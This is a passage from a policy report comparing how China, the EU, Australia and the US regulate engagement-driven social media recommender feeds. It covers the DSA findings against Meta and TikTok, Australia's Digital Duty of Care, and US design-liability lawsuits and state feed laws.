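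They recommend that independent bodies measure how easily people can find and use the controls, and publish a ranking of the apps. They also want recommenders to give weight to variety and to the authority of sources, using a whitelist of state research institutes, good universities and well-known scholars. Both work at an institute that promotes popular science, so the whitelist would help their cause. It would also give the state another way to decide what people see.

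### Prices and delivery times

In January 2026 the CAC issued a trial "negative list" of practices that lifestyle services (food delivery, ride-hailing, freight, online shopping, travel and ticketing) should avoid. TechNode reported that 14 platforms had adopted 63 measures and made 139 commitments by May. Most of the reported changes concern prices and working conditions rather than feeds. For example, delivery platforms largely stopped fining riders for late orders, and several promised not to assign orders based on a rider's age or gender.

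The list does affect what companies do with inferred preferences. According to Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026), platforms promised not to charge people different prices for the same thing, under the same conditions, because of their browsing history, tastes or willingness to pay. A travel site may still infer that Ana would pay extra for a sea view, but it may not charge her more than another customer for the same room. The promise wouldn't prevent the general rise in hotel prices that Kaye modelled. The travel site Qunar also promised to improve how it gets users' consent to personalised recommendations.

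The CAC admitted that some platforms had fixed only some of their problems, or were reluctant to act until competitors did. This supports the argument for common rules, because companies evidently feared losing out by moving first. It also shows that a common rule removes that fear only if companies expect the regulator to enforce it against everyone.

### A separate mode for under-16s

The strictest rules on feeds are still a draft. In September 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China published proposed regulations on minors' use of the internet (*国家互联网信息办公室关于《国务院关于保障未成年人健康安全使用网络的规定（征求意见稿）》公开征求意见的通知*, 2026). The comment period closed on 17 October, and no final version seems to have appeared since.

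The Chinese draft would let under-16s use video, social media and games, but only in a "minor mode" that filters content and lets guardians manage when, for how long and for what purposes a child uses a device. Australia, by contrast, bars under-16s from holding accounts on many social media platforms. The Chinese draft would ban under-18s from services that encourage addiction, and nearly all of them from services for socialising with strangers. Companies could not build models that lead minors to emotional dependence, addiction or overspending. The draft encourages special pools of videos for minor mode, but doesn't specify how a recommender should rank them.

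To apply these rules, an app must know which users are children. The draft lists identity documents, face checks and behaviour patterns as ways to find out. An app might therefore guess a user's age from what she watches, so a law against the misuse of inference would lead companies to infer more. An app could also mistakenly put an adult with childish tastes into minor mode, and the draft requires companies to hear appeals.

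A company that failed to provide minor mode where required would face a fine of at least 100,000 yuan, the maximum under the 2022 Provisions. The fine could reach 1 million yuan, or ten times the company's illegal income if that income was 1 million yuan or more. In serious cases regulators could close the app. China had more than 200 million internet users aged 6 to 19 in December 2025, according to Xinhua's *China drafts guidelines to strengthen online protection for minors* (2026).

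### Have feeds or habits changed?

There is good evidence that companies have changed their apps, since users can see the new buttons and Xiong tried some of the first ones. The evidence that people now watch more varied videos, or spend less time on them, is much weaker. Official announcements give the number of measures companies have taken and commitments they have made, but not the effects on users. Wang and Zhang's account suggests that the controls have had little effect, though this is only their own observation.

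Kuaishou's engineering results also give some reason for doubt. In 2025, the year the campaign ended, its engineers cited the extra time people spent in its apps as an achievement of OneRec, their new recommender. The company was evidently still treating time spent as a measure of success while it promised regulators a "positive algorithm". More time isn't the same as addiction, though, and users may have valued it.

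Researchers could measure the effect of the user controls with a randomised trial. *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin’s Personalized Recommendation Algorithm* (2025) is a registered plan, without results, for a similar trial at Peking University testing whether different messages lead people to turn personalisation off. A larger trial could follow people who turn it off because of a message and compare their viewing, sleep and satisfaction with those of people who never received one. Platforms could also randomly give some users a prominent "Explore More" button and leave it in the settings for others. The regulator could require such trials under its existing powers to inspect algorithms, and publish the results.

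## The European Union, Australia and the United States: duties, user choice and liability

China's regulators tell companies what their recommenders should promote as well as what they should avoid. The European Union, Australia and the United States mostly let companies choose what their recommenders optimise, and intervene when the results look harmful. In the EU and Australia, platforms must assess their own designs for risks, and a regulator can penalise a platform that does this badly without showing that its feed injured any particular person. In the United States, most of the pressure has come from lawsuits, in which plaintiffs have to convince a jury.

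| | Who has to act | What somebody has to prove | Possible cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Digital Services Act | The platform, then the European Commission | The platform did too little to assess or reduce a risk | Up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Australia: Digital Duty of Care | The platform, then the eSafety Commissioner | The platform failed in its duty of care | Up to A$109.2 million, in the government's draft |
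| US: personal injury suits | The injured user | The design was negligent and was a substantial factor in the injury | Whatever damages the court awards |
| US: New York and California statutes | The platform, then the state's attorney general | The platform gave a minor a personalised feed without a parent's consent | Civil penalties |

Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $165 billion, so 6 percent would have been nearly $10 billion, while A$109.2 million is less than Meta earned in a day.

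### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) of October 2022, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022), requires platforms to explain in plain language the main criteria their recommenders use and why some count for more than others. X has published numerical weights, but a platform can meet this requirement in words alone. If a platform offers several ways to order a feed, users must be able to switch between them from the feed itself. This should spare them the search through settings that Xiong described in China.

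Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, have stricter duties. Article 38, quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires them to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling is the EU's term for automated use of personal data to evaluate things such as a person's interests or behaviour. A reverse-chronological feed can meet this requirement, and so can a list of the most popular items in the country. An unprofiled feed may therefore still rank by engagement, as long as it uses engagement across all users rather than the user's own.

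Article 34 requires the largest platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include serious harm to people's mental well-being, and the assessment must consider the design of the recommender. Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks. It suggests testing and adapting the recommender, but doesn't specify what it should optimise.

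These duties cover foreseeable harm as well as actual harm. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can therefore act without settling whether feeds caused the decline in teenagers' mental health. It has to show that a platform overlooked a risk it should have seen, or did too little about it.

### The findings against Facebook and Instagram

In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's "addictive design" broke these rules. The European Commission's notice, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender. On 10 July the Commission made the same preliminary finding about Facebook and Instagram.

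The European Commission alleges in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) that these features constantly supply new content, encourage the urge to keep scrolling, and put the brain into "autopilot mode". This is close to what Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. The Commission also says that Meta disregarded information about how long minors used the apps at night. The Commission drew on Meta's internal documents and risk assessments, published research, and interviews with specialists, including some in behavioural addiction.

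The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective screen-time breaks, and make the recommender "less engagement-oriented". An inspector could easily check the defaults, but the request about the recommender is much vaguer. Meta could reduce the weight of watch time by a tenth, or add a prediction of survey answers to its formula, and call the result less engagement-oriented.

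Meta replied that the findings fail to account for Teen Accounts, which it introduced after the investigation began. A spokesperson said parents can use these accounts to block Instagram at night and cap use at 15 minutes a day (Taha, 2026, *EU threatens Meta with hefty fine over 'addictive design'*). The Commission had already objected that teenagers can easily dismiss Meta's time-management tools, including those on by default, and that parental controls work only for parents with the time and skill to learn them.

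The Commission's summary does not give enough support for the complaint about dismissals. A high rate of dismissals could mean that the tool is weak or, as in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, that most users still wanted to watch. To tell which, the Commission would need to know what those users thought of the time they spent, or what they did when the tool was harder to dismiss.

### The finding against TikTok's For You feed

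On 6 November 2026 the European Commission addressed the recommender itself in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. The document describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the more a user interacts with one kind of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission argues that this can be harmful when the content concerns sadness, isolation or body image.

Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the European Commission's press release. If a user keeps watching videos about weight loss, the recommender treats this as interest and shows more of them, whether the user is enjoying them or getting more distressed. The Commission says the "not interested" button may not be enough to change the feed, because TikTok prioritises viewing time over a user's request to see less of something. It found that TikTok had not properly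 assessed this risk or dealt with it effectively.

Officials told reporters that they had chosen to study videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day". Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that the officials obtained internal documents and examined about 20,000 videos, with advice from specialists in mental health and system design. They said they didn't need access to the exact algorithm. They wouldn't describe their tests in detail because they feared platforms would learn to pass them.

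The secrecy makes sense for a regulator, but outsiders can't yet judge the evidence. Public audits support the claim that TikTok's feed quickly follows what a user watches, but the evidence on the button is mixed. According to Martin, the Commission found that the button stops working after a while. In Kaplan and colleagues' tests, rejected topics came back in only some runs, after the accounts had started watching them again.

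TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). A spokesperson said users have direct and intuitive control over what they see.

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for, stop using viewing time to choose videos, make its controls easier to find, and test the recommender regularly. Dropping viewing time would be a drastic change. Few views on TikTok lead to a like, so the recommender would lose most of its evidence about people who watch without tapping anything. Their feeds would probably get duller, and TikTok would discover fewer of their unstated tastes. But a girl who spends a long time watching dieting videos would no longer be shown more of them for that reason, though she still would if she liked them. None of the experiments described in earlier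 sections removed viewing time from a short-video feed, so the size of either effect is a guess.

Officials described the case as the first in which EU regulators directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. It concerns only the recommender, whereas the earlier findings criticised recommenders along with scrolling and notifications.

TikTok had developed its own remedy, which it calls dispersion, to break up runs of similar videos, but the Commission considers it ineffective. Martin also recounts a Bloomberg report about Chase Nasca, who died by suicide at 16, in February 2022, after TikTok had shown him one video after another about sadness and suicide. According to an internal TikTok review, Nasca was in a control group of about 10 percent of users, from whom TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Moehring and colleagues recommend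 experiments of this kind, called holdout experiments. Such experiments can show whether a safety measure works, but the company needs a rule for ending them once it has reason to think the measure protects people.

### What "preliminary" means

A preliminary finding sets out the Commission's case against a company and is not a final decision. The company can then read the investigation file and reply in writing, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators. The Commission may then decide that the company broke the law and fine it. It may also accept binding commitments, as it did in December 2025 over TikTok's advertising records. The July and November findings do not currently require Meta or TikTok to change their feeds.

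Julian Morgan's *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) notes that about 17 months passed between the preliminary findings against X and the final decision. At that pace, a decision on Facebook and Instagram would come in December 2027 and one on TikTok's For You feed in April 2028, with years of appeals to follow. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, has said that Meta must change its design or face a non-compliance decision.

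Morgan also thinks the findings may not survive a court challenge. A public authority may punish a company only under a rule clear enough for the company to know what was required. The DSA never defines addictive design and doesn't mention infinite scroll, autoplay or optimising for engagement. The Commission could have published guidelines on such risks after a public consultation, as it did on protecting minors, but it went straight to accusing individual companies. Morgan concludes that the findings work best as an opening offer in a negotiation.

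This objection is stronger against some of the Commission's demands than others. Article 34 names both recommender design and mental well-being, so Meta had good reason to expect that it would have to assess how one affects the other. The demands that autoplay be off by default and that TikTok not use viewing time are harder to infer from the text.

New legislation could supply the missing rules. In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials said the TikTok investigation directly inspired that provision. The word "solely" may weaken it, because a company could comply by adding a survey prediction with a tiny weight to its formula, which might hardly change its feeds.

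### Australia: asking users which feed they want

Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on many social media platforms since December 2025. Its later proposals cover users aged 16 and over and are based on user choice.

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, published the position paper *Recommender Systems* in May 2026. It accepts that recommenders help people find relevant material, but argues that those which don't put safety first can spread harmful content and encourage excessive use. Platforms can optimise for engagement, time spent, users' needs, variety or a mixture of these, and the paper treats this choice as the company's responsibility. It warns that single solutions are often simplistic and can cause new problems.

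At that time eSafety had limited power over ranking. Under the Basic Online Safety Expectations, the government expects platforms to take reasonable steps to make their recommenders safe, for instance by letting users opt in or out, or giving weight to authoritative sources and variety. eSafety can make companies report on what they have done, but the expectations aren't binding.

On 8 September the government published a draft law to replace them with a Digital Duty of Care. *My feed, My Way*, the announcement by Prime Minister Albanese and Communications Minister Wells, explains the part about feeds. Platforms would have to notify new and existing users and ask them to choose a default, either opting in to personalised recommendations or opting out and seeing the friends and creators they follow.

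The bill was before Parliament by mid-October, and a Senate committee examined it in November. Parliament passed it on 25 November 2026 (Smalley, 2026, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*; So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). According to Smalley, the law gives users the right to opt out of algorithmic feeds and requires annual written risk assessments that must cover major design changes such as endless scrolling. The duties had not yet taken effect on the day of the vote.

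The September announcement and Telecompaper's *Australia introduces Digital Duty of Care bill for online platforms* (2026) both give a maximum penalty of A$109.2 million, while Smalley mentions possible fines of billions of dollars. Separate penalties for many breaches could add up to billions. The House of Representatives amended the bill, according to the contents of the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's report, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026).

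Asking every user is better than offering an option that people have to find for themselves. It also produces a stated preference about the feed as a whole, which companies rarely collect. But users' answers will depend on how the platform words the question and how good the alternative is. Few people would opt out twice if the alternative were as neglected as Zhihu's was in 2022. Platforms also have a reason to want users to opt in, because people with roughly chronological feeds spend much less time on the platform.

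The September announcement also doesn't specify the order in which people who opt out will see posts from friends and creators. If a platform may still rank those posts by predicted engagement, opting out removes strangers' posts but not the bias towards posts that provoke replies. On X, Epstein and colleagues found a mismatch between the feed and users' values even among posts from accounts they followed.

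Switching off a ranked feed may also not undo its earlier effects. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, people who switched off X's ranking kept seeing posts from activists they had started to follow while it was on.

For under-18s, the law relies less on choice and requires services, including games, apps and chatbots, to protect them from addictive features and from listed kinds of content, such as posts that encourage eating disorders or promote hostile ideas about women. Some critics want the law to go further. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) described the draft's protections as narrow and contrasted them with the DSA, in which a wider set of risks is central.

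### The Los Angeles verdict

In the United States, plaintiffs have had to prove harm case by case. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive features. Verfassungsblog's *Towards a Legal Concept of Digital Well-Being* (2026), published the next day, described the verdict as a sign that legal disputes over social media were shifting from content to design.

The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court papers as K.G.M., said she had used YouTube from the age of six and Instagram from nine. She said she had become unable to stop, and that this had worsened her depression and suicidal thoughts. TikTok and Snap, which she had also sued, settled before the trial. Her lawyers argued that Meta and YouTube had designed their apps negligently and failed to warn users of the danger. They cited features including infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications.

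The jury agreed on both counts and found that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her injuries, which is a lower standard than being the main cause. It awarded $3 million in compensation, with Meta to pay 70 percent and YouTube 30 percent. It then added $3 million in punitive damages, bringing Meta's share to $4.2 million and YouTube's to $1.8 million. Both companies disputed the verdict, and Google, which owns YouTube, said it would appeal.

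Six million dollars is trivial for these companies, but K.G.M.'s case was a bellwether, a case tried early to help both sides judge what similar ones are worth. More than a thousand others were waiting in the same California proceedings. If a thousand plaintiffs each won as much as she did, the total would be $6 billion. Other juries could decide differently, and plaintiffs who used the platforms for less time, or whose illnesses have other likely causes, will have weaker cases.

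The verdict is limited evidence about recommenders. The jury considered a set of features together, and their effect on one person, so its decision can't show how much the ranking contributed. The verdict also doesn't settle the scientific dispute over harm to teenagers, because a jury needs only to find a claim more likely than not on the evidence that two sets of lawyers presented.

### Cases brought by states

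A day earlier, a jury in Santa Fe had ordered Meta to pay $375 million to the state of New Mexico. The state mainly argued that Meta had breached consumer-protection law by misleading the public about how safe its apps were for children, including from sexual exploitation. Unlike K.G.M., the state didn't have to show that a feature made a particular child ill, and it could rely on the company's own public statements. The verdict therefore has little bearing on ranking, since a company could comply by describing its feed more honestly.

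Taha reports that in June 2026 Meta failed to get a court to dismiss claims by 29 state attorneys general that it made Facebook and Instagram addictive to children. The federal court in Oakland, California, had scheduled their case for trial in August. TikTok recently settled with Alabama, but European officials told Martin that the settlement "does not go as deep" into the recommender as their own case.

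### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Two American laws make it hard to sue over what a feed shows. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. The First Amendment to the Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, including an editor's choice of what to print.

If a girl sues because her feed filled up with dieting videos and she became ill, her lawyers could describe the injury in several ways.

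| What harmed her | The main obstacle |
|---|---|
| Other users' videos about dieting | Section 230, because other people made the videos |
| The company's decision to recommend those videos to her | Section 230 in some courts, and the First Amendment if the recommendation is the company's own speech |
| An endless feed that kept her awake until three every night | The company will reply that what kept her awake was the videos |

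US appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects platforms' recommendations. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok's feed had shown her. The court held that Section 230 didn't protect the recommendation because it was TikTok's own expression. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), another appeals court rejected a claim that Facebook's ranking had helped to radicalise the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston, because it considered arranging posts to be part of publishing them.

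Plaintiffs can get past Section 230 by arguing that a recommendation is the company's own speech, but the company can then claim that the First Amendment protects that speech. Plaintiffs therefore prefer to sue over design, as K.G.M. did. The judge in her case told jurors not to hold the companies responsible for the content of the posts and videos she had seen.

Judges disagree about which features count as design rather than publishing. In November 2023, the federal judge overseeing a large group of similar lawsuits assessed the apps feature by feature. She allowed claims about weak parental controls and about making accounts hard to delete. She rejected claims about endless feeds and about using algorithms to promote addictive engagement, because in her view these concerned publishing. Under that ruling, American plaintiffs could not directly challenge the feature at the centre of the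 European case against TikTok.

The US Supreme Court has not decided how far the First Amendment protects feeds that optimise engagement. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it held that a platform engages in expression, as a newspaper editor does, when it selects and orders posts according to its own standards. But it did not rule on feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that a feed might get less protection if it automatically shows each user whatever the software predicts they will like.

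Few feeds fit that description exactly. X's ranking formula applies the same weights to a post about gardening as to one about abortion, and it uses predictions based on users' behaviour. But people at X set the weights, penalise some kinds of post and decide how much variety to add. Companies that want constitutional protection now have a reason to emphasise these choices, although they have often told the public that their feeds merely reflect users' interests.

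### New York and California

New York and California have avoided the problem of proving injury by regulating feeds in advance. New York passed its Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act in June 2024, and California passed a similar law, SB 976, three months later. Both require a parent's consent before a platform may give anyone under 18 an "addictive feed", defined mainly as one that selects or orders users' posts using information about the viewer or the viewer's device. Without consent, a minor can still search and see posts from accounts she follows.

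The definition covers personalised feeds, whether or not they optimise engagement. A feed ranked by predictions of what a teenager would consider worth her time needs consent because those predictions use her data, while a feed that showed every teenager in the state the same hundred most-watched videos probably wouldn't. The laws therefore restrict some of the alternatives that researchers hope would serve young people better, including the long-term-value recommenders that Moehring and colleagues propose for minors, but permit some crude ranking by engagement.

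New York's law takes effect 180 days after the attorney general finalises the rules for implementing it. The attorney general proposed these rules in September 2025, including ways to check ages and obtain consent.

California's law restricting feeds has been in the courts since late 2024. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, argued that the law violates the First Amendment. In September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block the restriction on feeds. It reasoned that whether a recommender expresses anything depends on how it works, and that a trade association couldn't establish this for all its members at once. The court did block a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default, which it considered a content-based restriction. Meta, Google and TikTok filed separate lawsuits in November 2025, in which each can describe its own software.

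Until 1 January 2027, California's restriction applies only where a platform actually knows that a user is a minor. From that date, platforms must take reasonable steps to find out. The appeals court thought it too early to rule on this requirement. It may be the most intrusive part of the law, because a platform can't identify children without checking adults as well. Under the DSA, by contrast, the duty to protect minors doesn't oblige a platform to process extra personal data to find out which users are minors.

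### Does liability for design become liability for speech?

Critics of these lawsuits and laws argue that design can't be separated from speech. If Instagram kept infinite scroll, autoplay and every notification but showed only videos of paint drying, they say, nobody would stay up until three watching. They argue that the features hold people only because of what other people have posted, so a court that punishes the features is punishing a publisher for offering too much that readers want to see. They compare the features to newspapers putting their most gripping stories on the front page and novelists ending chapters on cliffhangers. They also argue that a company facing such suits will protect itself by removing anything that might upset someone, including posts by teenagers who write about their own depression and find help that way.

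The same concern has arisen in Australia. Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, warned that so broad a duty might discourage free expression, and conservative parties attacked the bill on similar grounds. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, replied that the bill gave control to people, not the government.

Defenders of design liability answer that a default setting or a ranking objective is conduct. The paint example shows that a feed needs interesting posts to hold people, but it doesn't follow that the design adds nothing. Researchers can keep the videos the same, turn autoplay off for half the users, and measure the difference. Nobody drinks too much in a bar that serves only water, yet a law on closing times regulates the bar and not the recipe for beer. (Beer has no constitutional protection, of course, so the comparison shows only that the two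 things can be separated.)

One way to apply this distinction is to ask whether complying with a rule would require the company to know what a post is about. A company could turn autoplay off by default, or stop using viewing time, without knowing this. Australia's duty to protect minors from posts that promote hostile ideas about women would require it to know. The European case against TikTok falls between the two. The Commission identified the harm by subject, since it worries about repeated videos on weight loss, but it could ask for a remedy that applies to repeated videos on any subject.

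A rule that passes this test can still harm speech. If a government banned a newspaper from consulting sales figures when choosing its front page, the newspaper would object, even though the ban applied to every story. A limit on ranking objectives similarly restricts how a publisher decides what to put first. The argument that these rules regulate conduct is therefore more convincing for rules about defaults, which leave every post available and can be reversed by the user, than for limits on objectives. It is also more convincing for a feed based only on users' behaviour than for one that reflects somebody's judgement about what is worth reading.

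An award of damages also doesn't specify what a company must change. After the Los Angeles verdict, Meta could make its apps easier to defend in court by ending autoplay for teenagers, or by hiding posts about food and weight from them, including posts by people recovering from an eating disorder. The jury ordered neither, so Meta can choose. A statute or a regulator's decision that names the feature leaves less room for hiding posts instead, provided that companies can read the rule before they are fined for breaking it.
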